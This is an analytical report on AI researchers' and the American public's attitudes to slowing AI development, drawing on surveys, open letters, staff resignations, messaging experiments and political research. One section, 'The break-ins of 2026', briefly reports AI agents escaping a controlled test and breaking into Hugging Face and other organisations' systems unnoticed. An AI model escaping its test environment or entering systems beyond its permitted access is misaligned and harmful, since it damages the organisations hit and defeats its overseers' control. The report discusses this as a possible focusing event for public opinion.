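The last two rows refer to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", which is broader than extinction alone. The median doubled between the two surveys, but this exaggerates the change, as the mean rose by only about two percentage points. In 2024, 51 per cent of respondents put the chance at 10 per cent or more, so the median would have been lower if a few of those who answered "10" had answered "5".

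Researchers who believe AI is dangerous do not always want to slow it down. If 51 per cent of researchers see at least a 10 per cent chance of something like extinction and only 34 per cent want slower progress, then at least one in six sees that much danger and does not want to slow down. Some of them may think the benefits are worth the risk, or that delay would not reduce it. Others may not have meant their estimate very seriously. More research on AI safety, which would require them to give up less, has much wider support, at 72 per cent.

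Nine in ten of the researchers invited in 2024 did not reply, and worried people may have been more likely to reply. AI Impacts' *FAQ*, which mostly concerns the 2023 survey, describes several precautions against this, including leaving risk out of the invitation and paying people to take part. Respondents who had thought little or not at all about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave the same median as everyone else, 5 per cent, so enthusiasts for AI safety cannot explain that result. By contrast, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a self-selected audience at Harvard University whose median answer to a similar question, before the event began, was between 40 and 60 per cent.

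Opinion may have shifted by late 2026, though the evidence is thin. The news site Cybernews surveyed 103 researchers online between 1 and 9 October 2026, and nearly 40 per cent thought developers of the most advanced systems should slow down, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the researchers in a new survey favour slowing or stopping. This is probably the same poll, and if so, somewhat more than a tenth want to stop. Even a random sample of 103 people has a margin of error of about ten percentage points, so the poll is too small to show that reluctance has risen from 34 per cent.

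These surveys also tell us little about the views of researchers at the companies that train the most capable models. AI Impacts thinks its sample probably contains too few of them, because those companies now publish less at the conferences from which it draws names. Interviews partly fill this gap. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews with 25 leading researchers at universities and at companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Twenty of them named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. Academics were more sceptical than company researchers that it would lead to explosive growth. The company researchers may know more about the newest systems, but people who expect AI to transform the world are also more likely to take a job building it.

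### What the open letters asked for

The best-known public statements by AI researchers and their allies differ considerably in what they requested and from whom. In an open letter of March 2023, the Future of Life Institute asked all AI laboratories to pause training of any system more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. If they did not do so quickly, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium. No leading laboratory paused, and Elon Musk, a prominent signatory, started his own AI company that same year.

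In a 2024 letter reported by The Hill, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic asked the companies to give up any agreement that forbids criticism over risk. They complained that broad confidentiality agreements prevented them from voicing their concerns to anyone but the companies themselves. They did not ask anyone to slow down. Six of the 13 withheld their names.

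In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a much shorter statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. The Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, counted more than 50,000 signatories. The proposed prohibition is closer to a pause with very demanding conditions than to a permanent ban. The statement matches the position of the Americans who told pollsters they would accept superhuman AI once someone had proved it safe.

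On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading companies published *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to back international work on the technical and governance tools that would let people control the pace of automated AI development, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. They were requesting the means to slow down later, so someone who opposes any slowdown now could sign it in good conscience.

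The letter's mild wording probably helps explain who signed it. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said his company had helped shape the language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter. Over three years, the request had shrunk from an immediate halt to a plan for making a later slowdown possible, and the signatories had come to include the people with the most control over frontier development. They also accepted that it was too risky for any company to slow down alone, a belief that depends on how companies and countries compete.

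The GitHub user akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, saved a copy of the signature list on launch day. Of its 1,134 signatories, 533 worked at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google and 62 at Meta. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, counted 1,224 signatories a day later, and the software developer Simon Willison gives a total of 1,324. Not all of them build models, since the list includes a recruiter, an account executive and a content producer. In akrolsmir's copy, 267 people, nearly a quarter of the total, signed anonymously, although their bosses had also signed the letter or their employers would soon endorse it.

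These numbers range from a negligible to a substantial share of each company's workforce. Google's parent company, Alphabet, reported about 183,000 employees at the end of 2024, and Meta reported about 74,000, so roughly one Google employee in a thousand signed, and a slightly smaller share at Meta. Most employees at both companies don't work on frontier AI, so the share among those who do must be higher. Anthropic is far smaller, and its 533 signatories would be about a fifth of a staff of 2,500, or a tenth of a staff of 5,000, which is a large proportion for any public statement by employees.

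### Leaving, staying and supporting a ban

Jacob Coxon, one of the signatories from Anthropic, resigned six weeks later, on 8 September 2026. He had spent three years training models at Anthropic and OpenAI, according to City AM's *Anthropic researcher quits as colleague warns AI could ‘kill all humans’*, and he accused both of racing towards self-improving superintelligence. He wrote that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that executives express more fear in private than in the press (Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026)). Researchers had left other companies with similar warnings, but Fortune (2026) notes that Anthropic had largely avoided such rebukes until then.

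Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science (research on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), confirmed much of this while still working there. He put the chance that AI will kill all humans within a decade at more than 10 per cent. He thought Anthropic was doing its best but had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence, and he considered the risk from present models low. Jason Wolfe, a researcher at OpenAI, called the pace "frankly terrifying" but said that no single company or country could solve the problem. Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who used to work at OpenAI, went further than Hubinger on timing, seeing "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term" (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*).

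Former Google DeepMind employees also supported Coxon, though not always for the same reason. Common Dreams quotes Alex Turner, who had left in June and agreed that many researchers believe they are building something that could kill everyone. Jonathan Richard Schwarz had left after seven years over the concentration of power in the laboratories. He also turned down offers from other AI companies, which is unusual, and important because the industry as a whole loses nothing when a researcher moves to a rival.

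People who fear that AI could cause human extinction can disagree about whether to keep working at the companies building it. The non-profit Palisade Research filmed interviews with current and former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and had released 12 when SMARTmania published *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind puts the chance of extinction at 10 per cent or more, a figure he calls "ridiculously high" in The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. He stays because he thinks his work lowers the risk, and says he would leave if he stopped believing that. Jeffrey Ladish left Anthropic because he thinks AI development needs real government oversight. Palisade admits that the interviewees are not a representative sample. It approached people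 through its own contacts, and safety teams were overrepresented. One interviewee, Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind, invites viewers to be suspicious of her because a laboratory pays her.

A few employees have asked for much stronger measures than those in the July letter. When Senator Sanders and Representative Casar announced their bill to ban superintelligence, several current employees of AI companies endorsed it, according to Fortune's *Bernie Sanders bill would ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who works on safety systems at OpenAI, said that "we shouldn't be playing such games" with a technology that could go extremely right or extremely wrong. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, said that existential catastrophe was the most likely outcome of the present course and that a ban would be an improvement for the foreseeable future. Scholz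 had also signed *Pacing the Frontier*, so at least one signatory wants far stronger measures than those in its text.

### Researchers who reject the alarm

Many AI researchers think this fear of extinction draws attention away from more serious problems. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) think a few powerful voices dominate the public debate about AI. For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, they surveyed more than 4,000 researchers to find out whether that debate reflects what researchers think. Only 3 per cent named a threat to human existence as their biggest worry, according to Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*. More named malicious use (11 per cent), misuse (10), misinformation (9) and jobs (7).

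The 3 per cent and AI Impacts' median risk of 10 per cent can both be right, because the two surveys asked different questions. A researcher who thinks misinformation is certain and extinction has a one-in-ten chance may well name misinformation as the bigger worry. AI Impacts' own respondents ranked their concerns similarly. In the 2024 survey, 83 per cent thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, compared with 46 per cent for a powerful AI system with badly chosen goals.

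Each survey has critics. AI Impacts points out that O'Donovan and colleagues had a response rate of 4 per cent and apparently excluded a fifth of the completed questionnaires. AI Impacts has a competing survey, but the low response rate is a real weakness. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, critics of AI Impacts object that speculation about future catastrophes distracts from harms that AI already causes, such as discrimination and loss of privacy. People who hold this view may still support strict regulation, so they should not all be counted as advocates of faster AI development, though they differ from Coxon over what the rules should address.

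Others doubt the forecasts. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, the computer scientist Cal Newport recalls a former OpenAI engineer who was certain in 2023 that runaway self-improvement was months away. In the Cybernews poll, 52 per cent of researchers thought that even human-level AI would require a fundamental breakthrough, and 48.5 per cent expected AI's long-term effect on humanity to be fairly or very good. Researchers are also much more hopeful than the public about AI as a whole. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey cited by Portfolio, 56 per cent of AI experts, but only 17 per cent of American adults, expected AI to benefit the United States over the next 20 years.

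### Could staff slow AI by refusing to work on it?

Specialists at frontier companies have some leverage because they are scarce. Few people have trained one of the largest models, and much of what they know comes from failed runs. A company that loses them has to recruit from a handful of rivals or spend months training newcomers while expensive computers sit partly idle. Employees showed this leverage most clearly in November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, the chief executive. More than 700 of roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and he was back in charge within days. But they were defending him and did not ask anyone to slow AI development. Staying together also protected the value of their shares, which a strike against development would reduce.

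In 2018 Google's employees used the same power to restrain their company. Several thousand signed a letter against Project Maven, a contract to analyse drone footage for the US military, and about a dozen resigned. Google did not renew the contract, but the military continued the project with other contractors. Maven was also a small part of Google's business, so the company lost little by giving it up, whereas building more capable models is the core business of OpenAI and Anthropic.

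The most obvious limit on reluctant researchers' power to slow AI is that employers can replace them. If AI Impacts' sample is typical, about 12,500 of the roughly 20,000 conference authors it invited (63 per cent) are content with the current pace or would like a faster one. They have relevant training, but most could not run a frontier training project tomorrow, so an employer would still lose time. The delay would more likely be months than years, unless a large part of a team left at once and rivals refused to supply substitutes.

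High pay makes such an exodus less likely. AI companies pay much of their compensation in equity, which employees earn in stages, so employees usually have a reason to stay a little longer. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that Coxon left two months before his equity would have vested and said he therefore had nothing to gain by inflating Anthropic's valuation. Giving up the equity made him easier to believe, but few colleagues are likely to do the same. A researcher who expects AI to be dangerous whatever he does may also decide to stay for the money.

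Resignations also remove objectors from the team. Suppose that 20 people in a team of 100 object to a project and all 20 leave. The team is smaller for a while, but nobody who remains will argue against the next project, and the employer can hire 20 people who have read the news and still applied. The loss may be worse if those who left worked on safety, because a company can continue to increase a model's capability without them. These effects are the best argument for Nanda's decision to stay, but the argument is also convenient for anyone who wants to keep a well-paid job, and an outsider can't easily tell why someone stayed.

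So far very few people have resigned. Reports on Coxon's resignation name only a handful of others, compared with more than a thousand who signed the July letter. Signing takes little sacrifice by comparison, especially when the chief executive has signed too. None of the signatories promised to stop work if governments ignored them. A pledge to stop once a certain number of colleagues had agreed to do the same would be a stronger threat, since nobody would have to go first. The executives who signed don't need such a pledge, because they can order a slowdown themselves. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked for OpenAI and Google DeepMind, told Reuters that companies could stop unilaterally and that they exaggerate how much of the problem is coordination.

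Automation may reduce staff's leverage just as they have more reason to use it. The July signatories wrote that the leading companies think they may be close to automating AI research. If people do all the research and half of them stop, a company loses half its research capacity. If AI systems do 80 per cent of the work, the company loses only 10 per cent in the same strike. This assumes that each share of the work can continue without the other, which is too simple in practice. If a few steps still require human judgement, the people who perform them could hold up everything else, and their refusal would matter more than it does now. But there would be few of them, and an employer could choose them for their willingness to continue.

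## Does reluctance grow as AI becomes more capable?

Chalmers thought that most people might turn against building smarter-than-human machines as the prospect drew closer. Americans have become warier of AI since 2021, but their wariness has not risen in step with AI's capabilities. In the longest series of polls, nearly all the increase came between 2022 and 2023. Wariness hardly changed over the next three years, even though AI systems improved enormously.

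Testing his prediction requires repeating the same questions with the same wording. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five recent surveys and finds more negative than positive views in all of them. But the surveys asked different questions, so a difference between one pollster's 2023 result and another's 2026 result may reflect the wording rather than a change in opinion. Our World in Data notes that long-run comparable data on AI are rare.

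The main survey series cover AI in daily life or its effects on society. None includes a question about whether anyone should build machines smarter than humans, so they test Chalmers's prediction only indirectly.

### Five years of the same questions

Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) tracks across six surveys whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited. Other series are shorter. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) asks whether AI does more harm than good, Quinnipiac University (2026) asks the same about people's day-to-day lives, and YouGov (2025) asks whether AI's effects on society will be negative. Reuters/Ipsos has asked since March 2026 whether AI is having a negative impact on society, and The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports the latest result.

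| Series | Share giving the negative answer |
|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | 37% (2021), 38% (2022), 52% (2023), 51% (2024), 50% (2025), 52% (2026) |
| Gallup | 40% (2023), 31% (2025), 39% (2026) |
| YouGov | 34% (December 2024), 40% (March 2025), 41% (April 2025), 47% (June 2025) |
| Quinnipiac University | 44% (April 2025), 55% (March 2026) |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, expected impact on the US over ten years | 42% (February–March 2026), 39% (June–July 2026) |
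| Reuters/Ipsos, in The Straits Times | 36% (August 2026), 39% (September 2026) |

Pew ran its 2022 survey in December, a few weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the next one in the summer of 2023. In between, millions of people tried a chatbot for the first time and OpenAI released GPT-4. The Future of Life Institute published its letter asking for a pause, and hundreds of researchers and executives signed a statement from the Center for AI Safety that put AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war as an extinction risk. The 14-point jump coincided with both a large advance in capability and the most prominent warnings to date, so we can't tell from the dates alone which of them people were reacting to.

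The plateau is harder to reconcile with Chalmers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* points out that after 2023, AI systems became good enough to win the International Mathematical Olympiad, more than a decade before forecasters had expected. Yet Pew's total moved by two points at most. Part of the explanation may be that Pew's question measures the direction of a feeling but not its strength, so someone who was mildly concerned in 2023 and is terrified now would give the same answer both times.

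In other polls, part of the recent increase only reverses an earlier fall. Gallup's figure fell after 2023 and then returned almost exactly to its 2023 level, so alarm appears to be growing when 2026 is compared with 2025 but not when it is compared with 2023. Fear of extinction followed the same pattern. YouGov (2023) found 43 per cent of Americans at least somewhat concerned that AI would end the human race. The share was down to 36 per cent by December 2024, according to MarketingProfs, and back at 43 per cent by June 2025.

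Quinnipiac's 11-point rise in pessimism in a year looks like the best evidence of hardening opinion, but on balance most of the new pessimists seem to have been people who previously had no view. The share who expected more good than harm fell by only four points, while the share with no answer fell by seven. YouGov (2026) found that 26 per cent expected positive effects on society in June 2025 and 31 per cent did by the following April.

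A steady total can also hide opposite changes in different groups. Among adults under 30, the share in Pew's polls who are more concerned than excited rose from 42 per cent in 2023 to 55 per cent in 2026. Among those aged 50 to 64, it fell from 59 to 47 per cent. Both groups lived through the same improvements in AI, so capability cannot have affected them in the same way. In Gallup's polls, the share of under-30s who say AI does more harm than good also rose, from 27 per cent in 2024 to 47 per cent in 2026.

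### The break-ins of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) escaped from a controlled test at OpenAI and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without either company noticing at first. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had entered the systems of three organisations during tests. If growing capability makes people more reluctant by causing alarming events, these events should have increased reluctance.

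The September Reuters/Ipsos reading was the highest since the series began, which is consistent with reluctance growing as AI becomes more capable. But the pollsters interviewed only 1,277 people, and two samples of that size can easily differ by up to about four points by chance. The August reading of 36 per cent also came after the break-ins were public. Between the two polls, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, several AI companies called for a slower pace, and candidates campaigned for the midterm elections while neighbours protested about data centres. If opinion did change, any of these could account for the three-point rise.

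Some of the growth in unease had other causes, because it came before news of the break-ins. The increase Quinnipiac measured was complete by March 2026. The Annenberg researchers interviewed mostly the same people in the spring and again between 16 June and 19 July, and found no significant change in the impact people expected AI to have. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, so nearly all of the second interviews took place before the news. If the researchers interview the same panel again, they will be able to see whether the people who changed their minds had heard about the break-ins. Even that wouldn't show that the break-ins changed their minds, because people who follow AI news differ from those who don't and might have become more alarmed anyway.

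The political scientist John Kingdon argued in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) that known problems often get little attention until a crisis or disaster forces people to look at them. Thomas Birkland developed the idea in *After Disaster* (1997). He defined a "focusing event" as one that is sudden and fairly rare, does harm or shows that greater harm is possible, and becomes known to the public and policymakers at almost the same time.

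The Hugging Face attack fits that description fairly well, but it injured no one and produced no memorable pictures. That might not matter. The psychologist Paul Slovic observed that an accident with few casualties, such as the one at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, can cause great alarm if people take it as a sign that the operators do not understand their own technology. An AI that leaves its test without its makers noticing is such a sign. Still, voters have to hear about it and understand why it matters, and a break-in at a software company is easy to dismiss as another hacking story.

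In July and August 2026, the message-testing firm Engagious played arguments about AI risk to groups of conservative and liberal men and women, who turned dials to show their reactions. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that the account that worked with all four groups began with present problems such as jobs and harm to children, moved on to the Hugging Face attack, and only then reached future catastrophe. Mentioning the attack seems to help listeners move from familiar complaints to unfamiliar ones. The focus groups cannot show how much it contributed, because nobody heard the same account without it.

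### Why capability might make people afraid

Slovic also gave the standard explanation of why some risks frighten people more than expert estimates of harm would suggest. In *Perception of Risk* (1987), he described two broad qualities that shape lay judgements, dread and unfamiliarity. People dread a hazard most when they feel they have no control over it and it could kill many people at once. A hazard is most unfamiliar when it is new and its effects are delayed or hard to observe. Dread was the better predictor of how strictly people wanted governments to regulate a hazard.

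Machines that might escape human control inspire dread and are also strange to people. As AI becomes more capable, it may inspire more dread but seem less strange to people who use it every day, so Slovic's theory does not clearly predict that fear will grow. The link between perceived risk and support for restraint is better established. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) examined a 2023 survey of 1,099 Americans and found that those who saw more risk in AI were more likely to favour slowing it down or banning some advanced forms. This is a correlation at one point in time, and people who dislike AI for other reasons may well rate its risks higher.

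People can also fear AI without treating it as an urgent issue. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters in which 27 per cent thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct. Only 6 per cent of all voters, and fewer than one in ten of those who thought extinction likely, placed AI among their two most important issues.

Worry about jobs is more ordinary, and the evidence that it has grown is stronger. Pew found that the share of Americans expecting AI to lead to fewer jobs rose from 64 per cent in 2024 to 71 per cent in 2026. Among adults under 30, whose general concern grew fastest, it rose from 61 to 73 per cent. In Quinnipiac's polls, the share of employed people worried that AI might make their own job obsolete rose from 21 per cent in April 2025 to 30 per cent a year later. CNA's *Half of Americans fear AI could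 put someone in their household out* reports that in June 2026, after a run of layoffs that companies attributed to AI, 53 per cent feared it could put them or someone they live with out of work.

Worry about jobs may explain why opinion of AI worsened in 2026, but something else must have driven the decline the year before. In YouGov polling, the share of workers who thought AI would reduce the number of jobs in their industry fell from 48 per cent in August 2024 to 31 per cent in June 2025. Over much of the same period, the share of Americans expecting AI to harm society rose by 13 points.

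Reluctance might grow because people feel that AI threatens what makes them special. Between March and June 2025, the share of Americans very concerned that AI would diminish human creativity and drive rose from 44 to 49 per cent in YouGov's polls. Wiblin, who interviewed Pew's Eileen Yam for the 80,000 Hours podcast, says the public most fears personal and social decline, rather than science-fiction catastrophes. But these are fears about what people will lose by relying on machines, and someone can have them without caring whether humans remain smarter than machines.

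People may also protect their sense of being special without opposing AI. In *The AI Effect* (2023), the psychologists Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin found that people who had read about advances in AI rated distinctively human attributes as more essential to being human. Once machines master chess, for example, people might decide that chess was never what mattered. Changing their standards in this way would weaken the link between capability and reluctance. Most Americans have not needed to do so yet, since Gallup reports that they still think AI performs worse than people on all the tasks Gallup asked about in both 2023 and 2026.

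Warnings from the people who build AI could matter more than any of this, because a company that calls its own product dangerous seems to be speaking against its interest. The warnings do reach people. In the September Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69 per cent had followed the news that major AI companies wanted a slowdown. But some people will take the warnings as advertising for how powerful the products are.

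*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) gives reasons to doubt that warnings of extinction produce a public movement, including people's reluctance to think about death and the difficulty of imagining exponential growth. In a test of messages on 1,063 people, the risks to jobs and to children motivated people most, and existential risk ranked last in every demographic group. The warnings may still have affected opinion, because a message can change beliefs without making anyone want to act.

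### What happens when researchers vary the message

Experiments can separate the effects of causes that are reported in the news at the same time. Researchers randomly assign people to read different things, then ask everyone the same questions, so differences between the groups' answers come from what they read or from chance. Few such experiments on AI risk have appeared in 2025 and 2026.

The largest study is Hoes and Gilardi's *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). In three experiments with 10,800 participants in total, people read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, stressed its immediate harms or emphasised its benefits. Those who read about catastrophe became more concerned about it and no less concerned about present harms such as biased systems. Participants were still much more worried about immediate harms than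 about catastrophe. Warnings can therefore increase fear, at least in the few minutes after people read them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review that covers the result, adds that such warnings might still divert funding and regulators' attention from present harms even if they do not distract individuals.

An experiment by Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang comes closest to testing Chalmers's prediction because it varied how near the event seemed. In March 2024, they surveyed 2,440 American adults. According to UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI*, three groups read that experts expected AI to become capable of replacing workers in many professions, from software engineers to nurses, with each group given a different year (2026, 2030 or 2060). A fourth group read no forecast. All four groups then estimated when machines would take over their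 jobs, said how worried they were, and gave their views on policies, including limits on automation.

ScienceBlog reports that people moved their estimates slightly earlier but that their support for the policies barely changed. Menon called Americans' beliefs about automation "stubborn". ScienceBlog also reports more worry about job loss among those who had read the most distant date, 2060, perhaps because they found that forecast easier to believe. If fear grew as the date approached, the 2026 group should have been the most worried and the most supportive of limits.

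This counts against the simplest version of Chalmers's idea, in which people object more as soon as they learn that the machines are close. It counts less against the version in which people object once they experience the machines, because reading a prediction that AI will replace nurses affects people much less than meeting an AI that has replaced one. The experiment was also about jobs, and people might react differently to a machine that could outthink and overpower them.

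Less dramatic messages can also change people's support for regulation. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, gave 2,142 Americans positive or negative accounts of AI's environmental impact. The positive account made people more optimistic about that impact, less supportive of regulation and more willing to subsidise AI. If a short text about electricity can do that, the public's views on AI policy are probably not very firm, and AI companies can try to change them too.

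The largest shift was in the study with the weakest design. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* compared the answers of 89 people before and after a talk and discussion at Harvard University in March 2026 about the risk of superintelligence. Their median estimate of the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment, if AI development went unimpeded, rose from about 50 to 70 per cent. There was no comparison group, and the audience had chosen to attend. An hour or two of argument may be more persuasive than a headline, but few members of the public will ever hear that much.

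In these two years, no researchers seem to have shown a random group what current systems can do and then asked them whether anyone should build smarter ones. Such an experiment would be cheap to run and would test Chalmers's prediction more directly than any of the polls.

### What keeps reluctance from growing

Chalmers's prediction assumes that people notice the event drawing closer. Gallup's respondents have seen AI improve, but gradually. Between 2023 and 2026, the share who think AI drives a car worse than a person fell by seven points, and the share who think it gives worse medical advice fell by five. Most of those who changed their minds now think AI is about as good as a person, not better. When opinion changes this slowly, there is no obvious moment for people to object. People can even expect the threshold soon and carry on as usual. In the Future of Life Institute's 2025 poll,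 49 per cent of adults thought that AI as good as human experts would exist within two years.

AI is also useful, and people who use it view it more favourably. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) found that about half of adults use chatbots and 24 per cent use them daily. In YouGov's June 2025 poll, 51 per cent of weekly users expected AI to have a positive effect on society, roughly double the share of the whole public.

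Dislike of AI may keep people from using it, so users' more favourable views don't necessarily show that use makes people comfortable. Annenberg's two survey waves suggest how this could work. In the spring, 46 per cent of non-users and 34 per cent of heavy users expected AI to have a negative impact on the country. By the summer the gap had doubled, to 54 against 29, and non-users had grown from 16 to 21 per cent of the public. Overall opinion barely changed, which is consistent with some people coming to dislike AI and no longer using it. Their move would have made non-users more negative on average and the remaining users more positive, without changing the total.

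Finding AI useful may not weaken people's support for restraint much either. In the same summer survey, 63 per cent of heavy users thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, compared with 71 per cent of non-users. The trend among young people also counts against the idea that familiarity breeds acceptance, since most of them use chatbots and their unease has grown faster than that of any other age group.

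Dependence goes further than usefulness, because it makes something hard to give up even for people who have come to dislike it. *Everyone Hates AI. Half of Them Use It* (2026), a software developer's newsletter, cites Gallup figures showing that the share of American workers who use AI every day rose from 4 per cent in 2023 to 15 per cent in 2026. Yet in October, 62 per cent of respondents to a poll reported by The Pulse of NH thought there was a high risk of people losing the ability to make their own decisions without AI.

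Samuel Butler expected that by the time people were alarmed enough to act, they would need the machines too much to give them up. This is a good argument against switching off existing systems, but a weaker one against limiting future ones. An accountant who cannot work without today's chatbot would keep it during a pause on training more capable models. She would give up only an improvement she has not seen, which people usually find easier than losing something they already use. No major poll has asked what users would sacrifice.

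Warnings can also lose their effect. Fear of extinction fell by seven points in the year after the warnings of 2023, when nothing catastrophic had happened, though it later recovered. Nobody would survive to see a warning of extinction proved right, and each year that the warning doesn't come true makes it sound less credible.

Predictions about jobs are easier to check. *Everyone Hates AI. Half of Them Use It* cites counts by the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas, in which American employers blamed AI for 121,401 job cuts in the first ten months of 2026, about one in five. In October they blamed it for only 1,265, the fewest of any month that year, and total announced cuts were down 44 per cent on 2025. Employers choose which reason to give, so these counts measure AI's effect on employment poorly. But if mass unemployment does not arrive, the worry that has roused the public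 most may fade while AI becomes more capable.

Party loyalty can stop reluctance from spreading to one party even as it deepens in the other. Republicans used to be the more worried party. In May 2023, 70 per cent of Donald Trump's voters and 60 per cent of Joe Biden's were worried that AI threatened humanity's future, according to i24NEWS's *Majority of Americans fear AI puts humanity’s future at risk*. By June 2025 the parties were level, with 50 and 51 per cent more concerned than excited, according to Pew Research Center's *Both Republicans and Democrats are more concerned than excited about AI* (2026). In September 2026, 53 per cent of Democrats and 29 per cent of Republicans called AI's risks very serious, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026).

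The three questions differ, so the size of the reversal is uncertain, but its direction is clear enough. President Trump backs rapid development. If his supporters adopt his position while Democrats become more worried, the national figure can stay flat for years, making it look as if nobody had reacted to AI.

So far, opinion has only partly sorted by party. Republicans' trust in businesses to use AI responsibly fell from 41 to 35 per cent in a year, the largest drop of any political group in Gallup's survey. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that similar shares of Republicans and Democrats in the September AP-NORC poll want the government to keep AI under human control. Asked which party would handle AI better, 23 per cent of adults chose the Democrats and 21 per cent the Republicans, while 39 per cent trusted neither.

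## Can public opinion produce laws that slow AI?

Several legislatures have passed laws on AI while the public was calling for more regulation, but none of these laws does much to slow the development of more capable systems. The American bill that would do so is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Sanders and Representative Casar. It had majority support in the Data for Progress poll but has not moved past committee. Research on how opinion affects policy suggests that popular proposals often stall in this way.

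### When governments follow opinion

Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page published the best-known study, *Testing Theories of American Politics*, in 2014. They collected 1,779 survey questions asked between 1981 and 2002 about proposed changes to US policy, and checked whether the government made each change within four years. For each question, they estimated support among people on middle incomes and among people richer than 90% of the population, and recorded which side the main interest groups were on. Middle-income opinion appeared to influence policy when considered alone, but its effect fell almost to zero once they accounted for the affluent and the interest groups.

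Other political scientists soon disputed this. In *When Do the Rich Win?* (2017), Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien re-examined the same questions and found that middle-income and affluent majorities had agreed on 1,594 of them. On the other 185, the affluent got their way 53 per cent of the time and the middle-income group 47 per cent. So the original study may show only that the two groups usually want the same things. Omar Bashir (2015) also argued that the study's statistical method tended to miss ordinary citizens' influence even where it existed.

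The paper also found that even when 80 per cent of the public favoured a change, the government made it only about 43 per cent of the time. Both sides can accept this result, and it matters more for AI than the one they dispute. American institutions give opponents many chances to block a law, so existing policy tends to stay in place. Slowing AI would require a large change, so a company that wants to continue needs only for Congress to do nothing.

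Paul Burstein concluded in a 2003 review of the research that public opinion has more effect on policy when an issue is important to the public. Jeffrey Lax and Justin Phillips examined 39 policies across the American states in *The Democratic Deficit in the States* (2012) and found that policy matched majority opinion only about half the time, but more often on issues that attracted attention. Pepper Culpepper explained why in *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011). Legislators rely on an industry's expertise and lobbyists when voters are not paying attention, but siding with the industry can lose them votes once voters are.

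Salience also has a tendency to wear off, because people who get some of what they want ask for less. Wlezien (1995) compared the public to a thermostat, which turns the heating on when a room is too cold and off again when it is warm enough. His model is a subtraction:

R = P* − P

Public demand for more regulation is the gap between how much regulation people want and how much they have. Suppose that on a scale from 0 to 10 the public wants AI regulation at 7 and has it at 2. Demand is then 5. A moderate law that raises regulation to 5 cuts demand to 2, although nobody has changed their mind about AI. If more capable systems then lead people to want regulation at 9, demand rises to 4.

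Wlezien developed the model to explain opinion on government spending, and found that support for more defence spending fell after spending rose. The model works only if people notice what the government has done. An obscure law would not change public demand for further laws, and a well-publicised but weak one might reduce that demand more than its effects justify.

### Was AI salient in the 2026 midterms?

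Democrats won control of both chambers of Congress on 3 November 2026, taking at least seven Senate seats and more than two dozen House districts from Republicans (Franzen, 2026, *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*). Many of them had campaigned against data centres, the warehouses of computers that train and run AI systems. On the same day, voters in dozens of places approved local limits on building data centres.

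Nazzaro and Frazin, in *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, cite an NBC News exit poll in which 23 per cent of voters called data centres "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33 per cent called them a "major" factor, for a total of 56 per cent. About 90 per cent rated corruption as crucial or major, and about the same share did so for the cost of living. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) also reports that data centres were a major factor for over half of voters.

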